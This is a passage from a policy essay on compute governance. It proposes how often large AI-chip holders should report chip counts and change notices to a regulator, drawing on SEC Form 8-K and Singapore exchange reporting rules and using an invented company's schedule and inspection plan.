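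Quarterly counts with a 15-day lag are a reasonable starting point for this company. By the 15th day, it should deliver only its totals by site and chip model. The list of chips received and disposed of can follow by the 45th day, after staff have had time to resolve discrepancies. A company that can't produce even a total in 15 days probably has problems with its records, unless it depends on landlords for the figures.

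### Frequent counts, rarer inspections

Most counts can come from the company's records, with a senior manager taking responsibility for them, so inspectors don't need to visit every site each quarter. SGX, the Singapore stock exchange, has suitable wording for this. When a company publishes interim accounts, its directors confirm that, to the best of their knowledge, nothing has come to their attention that could make the figures false or misleading in any material way. Two directors can sign for the whole board, and SGX doesn't expect them to commission an audit.

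The regulator's software can then check every count against the chips received and disposed of and against each site's power supply. Once a year, inspectors should also verify the count at all four sites over the same few days. Otherwise, a company could hide chips by moving them from site A to site B before the inspectors arrived at A, and back again before they went to B.

In each of the other three quarters, inspectors could visit one site without notice. They could draw it at random from the four sites each time, because staff would know which site was next if the order were fixed. With equal odds, site D would have only a 58% chance of at least one surprise visit in the year. Since most new chips will arrive there, inspectors could enter site D twice in each draw and the other sites once. Site D would then have a 78% chance of a visit, and each of the others 49%.

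### Notices for large changes

Suppose 60,000 chips arrive at site D on Monday 10 May. The next quarterly count is for 30 June, so the regulator will learn of the delivery on 15 July, 66 days after it happened. An event notice would shorten the wait to a few days.

In 2004 the SEC expanded the list of events that US companies must report on Form 8-K to 18 items and ruled out extensions of the four-business-day deadline, according to FindLaw's *SEC Accelerates and Expands Reporting of Significant Events on Form 8-K*. Share prices reflected news sooner after the expansion, and the improvement was greatest at the companies whose notices increased most. However, *The Quest for Improved Financial Market Transparency* (2014) found that yearly filings of Form 8-K rose by nearly 550% between 2000 and August 2004, and its results seemed to support the view that investors paid less attention to the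 notices because there were so many. Both findings could be true if investors reacted quickly to important notices and ignored many of the rest.

A compute regulator should therefore set a high threshold for change notices. If the invented company grew smoothly at 2.5-fold a year and had to send a notice after every 10% change, it would send about eight notices a year on top of its four counts, or about as many reports as a monthly schedule would require. With a 20% threshold, it would send about four notices a year.

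The company should measure the change from the most recent total it gave the regulator, whether in a count or a notice. That way, it can't avoid the threshold by splitting 60,000 chips into 12 deliveries of 5,000. If it follows the rule, the regulator's latest figure will be off by more than 20% for only a few days at a time.

The SEC's *How to Read an 8-K*, a guide for investors, explains that a company must file a notice within four business days of deciding that investors should no longer rely on its earlier accounts, even though the corrected accounts may come much later. A compute holder that finds a serious error could warn the regulator by the same deadline and send the correct figure when it has one.

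Companies can also report preliminary results of shareholder votes by the deadline and file the final results within four business days of learning them. The invented company could do the same with the count for a delivery it hasn't finished unpacking.

### Why notices can't replace the count

A missing notice doesn't always mean that nothing happened. Sanseverino and Suh, in *Are Current Disclosures Current?*, studied how often companies use Form 8-K to report large asset write-downs. Managers have some discretion over whether a write-down is large enough to report. They can also leave it for the next quarterly or annual report if they discover it while preparing that report.

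A fixed numerical threshold removes most of the discretion, but it doesn't reveal a holder that ignores the rule. US companies filed nearly 95% of their notices on time after the 2004 change, but that figure excludes events they never reported.

If the quarterly total has risen 30% since March and the company sent no notice, the regulator can look up the delivery dates in the list of chips received. Each count should also include a statement that the company sent every notice it owed, or that it owed none. SGX similarly requires mineral, oil and gas companies to say so if they did no exploration, development or production in the period.

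Compulsory notices may also reduce what holders volunteer. *Voluntary and mandatory disclosures* (Noh, So and Weber, 2019) found that companies that filed more Forms 8-K gave less voluntary guidance about their future results, and that this pattern became stronger after 2004. A regulator that learns about planned purchases in informal conversations could lose some of that information once it requires notices, so it should ask about plans on the quarterly form.

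SGX requires some life science and mining companies that listed before they were profitable to report each quarter how they used their cash and how they expect to use it in the next quarter. The mining companies must also explain any large differences from their projections. The invented company could likewise forecast its deliveries for the next quarter and explain why its previous forecast was wrong. A yearly plan is enough for new buildings. The largest sites can go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but even these will usually appear in at least one plan before they open.

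### Who should report more often

Size is the simplest test, because a few companies own most of the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Quarterly counts from these five companies would therefore cover most of the total, but they wouldn't show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, so owners should also name their largest customers in the yearly declaration.

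Until 2020, Singapore required companies with a market value above 75 million Singapore dollars to report quarterly. According to Mondaq (2020), this covered about 70% of companies on the exchange, and critics found the threshold arbitrary because it ignored risk. Mondo Visione reported that the exchange's regulatory arm agreed that a size test could miss the companies that most worried investors and regulators.

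Since February 2020, Singapore has required quarterly reports mainly from companies with known problems. As amended in October 2025, SGX's rule requires a company to report quarterly if its auditors have qualified or rejected its latest accounts, declined to give an opinion on them, or seriously doubted that it can stay in business. The company has a year to start and must continue while the problem lasts. Most other companies can report quarterly or half-yearly, with reports due within 45 days on either schedule.

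Business Times (2020) described this as an "ex post" approach, because it applies only after a company gets into trouble. Hong Kong and Australia instead require quarterly reports from groups of companies they expect to be riskier, without checking whether each one is.

An ex post test would be too slow on its own for chips. Inspectors can't find errors until a holder has reported for a while, and a holder that successfully conceals chips will have a clean record. Singapore's year of grace would add to the delay. If the invented company grew 2.5-fold a year, it would have 500,000 chips by the time its stricter schedule began.

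A regulator can avoid the weaknesses of both tests by using size to set the normal reporting interval and shortening it for holders that grow unusually fast or make serious mistakes. The numbers below are illustrative, and a regulator would have to adjust them to the holders in its country.

| Holder | Interval |
|---|---|
| Under 2,000 chips | No regular count |
| 2,000 to 20,000 chips | Half-yearly |
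| Over 20,000 chips | Quarterly |
| Over 20,000 chips, and grew by over 40% in each of the last two quarters | Monthly until growth slows |
| Over 20,000 chips, and missed a notice or made a serious error | Monthly for a year |

At 40% growth a quarter, a holder's compute increases nearly fourfold in a year, which is about OpenAI's recent rate. The test covers two quarters because a single large delivery could otherwise put an ordinary holder on the monthly schedule.

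Letting smaller holders report half-yearly would make the national total only slightly less accurate. If they own 5% of the declared chips and their true capacity is 64% higher than they last declared, the total is about 3% too low.

### Should holders choose their own schedule?

The SEC's proposal and Singapore's rule both let most companies choose between quarterly and half-yearly reports. The argument for choice is that companies know their own costs and their readers' needs. Butler and colleagues' historical results give this argument some support, since companies that chose quarterly reporting gained more from it than companies required to adopt it.

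The main objection is that a report also helps people who have no influence over the company's decision. For example, investors use one company's results to value its competitors, but the reporting company gets no reward for this. If each company weighs only its own costs and benefits, some will report less often than would be best for everyone.

This problem is much worse for chip counts. Suppose two extra counts a year cost the invented company $74,000 and are worth $30,000 to each of five governments. The counts are worth $150,000 in total, about twice what they cost, but the company receives none of that, so it would choose to report half-yearly.

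If holders could choose their reporting interval, those choosing longer ones would tend to be those with the most to hide or the largest deliveries ahead. The minimum frequency should therefore be mandatory for large holders, though they could always report more often.

Smaller holders can have more freedom, provided they all use the same form. Singapore sensibly requires a company that publishes quarterly figures in its own format to publish a half-yearly report in the exchange's format as well. Similarly, a small compute holder could send informal updates whenever it liked, but it would still have to submit its half-yearly count on the shared form.

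### The company's calendar

The invented company has more than 20,000 chips, so it reports quarterly:

| Counting date | Totals due | Details due | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December | 15 January | 14 February, with the yearly declaration | Inspectors verify the count at all four sites by 31 March |
| 31 March | 15 April | 15 May | Automatic checks and one surprise visit |
| 30 June | 15 July | 14 August | Automatic checks, one surprise visit and the total for a past date that the regulator chooses |
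| 30 September | 15 October | 14 November | Automatic checks and one surprise visit |
| Any day the total has changed by 20% | Four business days later | With the next quarterly details | Inspectors compare the notice with the supplier's records |

The totals show the number of chips by site and model, how many are running, and expected deliveries for the next quarter. The details include every chip received or disposed of, the highest and average totals for the quarter, and corrections to earlier counts. The yearly declaration adds longer-term plans, energy use, leases and the largest customers.

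In a typical year, the company might declare on 15 April that it held 200,000 chips on 31 March. Another 60,000 chips arrive at site D on 10 May and raise the total by 30%, so the company sends a notice by Friday 14 May. It confirms the new total of 260,000 in its June count.

In September the company sells 15,000 old chips from site B. This is a change of less than 6%, so the company sends no notice and first reports the sale in its September count of 245,000. In January, inspectors find 1,500 spare chips in a storeroom at site A. Delivery records show that the chips had been there since May of the previous year, so the company has to restate its June, September and December counts.

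The regulator might also ask in July for the company's total on 12 May, which was 260,000. If the company answers 200,000, either its daily records are unreliable or somebody entered the delivery under the wrong date.

### Half-yearly and monthly alternatives

If each notice takes ten hours, the company's four counts and four notices would take 280 hours a year and cost about $172,000. Two half-yearly counts without notices would cost $74,000. Switching to them would save $98,000, which is tiny next to $6 billion of chips, and the regulator would have to accept a largest gap of 64% instead of about 20%.

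A half-yearly schedule would work better if it kept the notices, which matter more when counts are less frequent. If the company sent every notice, the regulator would be nearly as well informed as with quarterly counts. But if the company missed one, the mistake could last for about 197 days, instead of 106 with quarterly counts.

Fewer counts also make it harder to see changes in growth. *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting with Semiannual* (2026) argues that fewer observations of company results delay the discovery of trends. A regulator needs at least three counts to see whether a holder's growth is speeding up, since two counts give only one growth rate. Three counts span six months if they are quarterly and a year if they are half-yearly.

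Half-yearly counts would make sense if growth slowed to about 1.6-fold a year, because they would then fall no further behind than quarterly counts do at 2.5-fold. Growth hasn't clearly slowed that much. Epoch AI sees some signs of slowing since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

Monthly reporting is a stronger alternative. It would cost the company about $271,000 more than the quarterly calendar with notices, which it could easily afford, and would reduce the largest gap from about 20% to 12%. It also doesn't depend on the company noticing when it has crossed a threshold. A regulator with no good way to check notices might reasonably prefer monthly totals.

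The case for quarterly rather than monthly counts depends partly on the regulator's resources. Monthly counts would triple the number of reports, which helps only if analysts read them, and the analysts could instead spend that time comparing the quarterly details with suppliers' records. Monthly totals would also show more precisely when the company receives new chips, so a leak would do more damage. For most large holders, the extra accuracy probably isn't worth the added work and risk, but it may be for a holder that is close to a legal limit or has already missed a notice.

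### Signs that the interval is wrong

After the first year, the regulator should look at the pattern of reports as well as the totals. The same problem can have several causes, and changing the interval will fix only some of them:

| Sign | Possible cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections increase each quarter | Staff are rushing, or the records are getting worse | Compare the 15-day totals with the 45-day details |
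| Many holders report late | The deadline is too short | Lengthen the lag, not the interval |
| A site's figures never change, or are suspiciously round | Staff are copying or estimating | Compare them with power use, then visit |
| Totals jump without a notice | Holders are missing notices, or the interval is too long | Check delivery dates, then move those holders to monthly counts |

If the 15-day totals are often wrong but the 45-day details are right, the company needs more time. If inspectors find the same mistakes in both, the underlying records are wrong, and neither a longer deadline nor a longer interval between reports will help. An increase in corrections during the first year may be good news, because inspectors are finding old mistakes.

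A repeated figure isn't proof of copying. By Epoch AI's estimates, the Abilene site had the same capacity in late December, mid-January and late March. Round numbers are more suspicious. If a site's chips come in servers of eight, its total will be a multiple of eight, and only one in 25 multiples of eight ends in two zeros. The invented company reports 16 site totals a year, so on average fewer than one should end that way. If six do, somebody is probably rounding.

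A large jump in a holder's total is less worrying when the holder sent a notice first. If holders report most jumps in notices and the next count confirms them, the timetable is working, even if the totals look erratic. If several holders' counts rise by more than 20% without notices, the regulator can't rely on notices to cover the time between counts and should ask for totals more often.

The interval can also be too short. If most large holders' totals change by less than 5% in each quarter for a year, and inspectors find few errors, the regulator could try half-yearly counts for some of them. It should keep collecting quarterly power data on those holders to see whether they start growing faster once they report less often.
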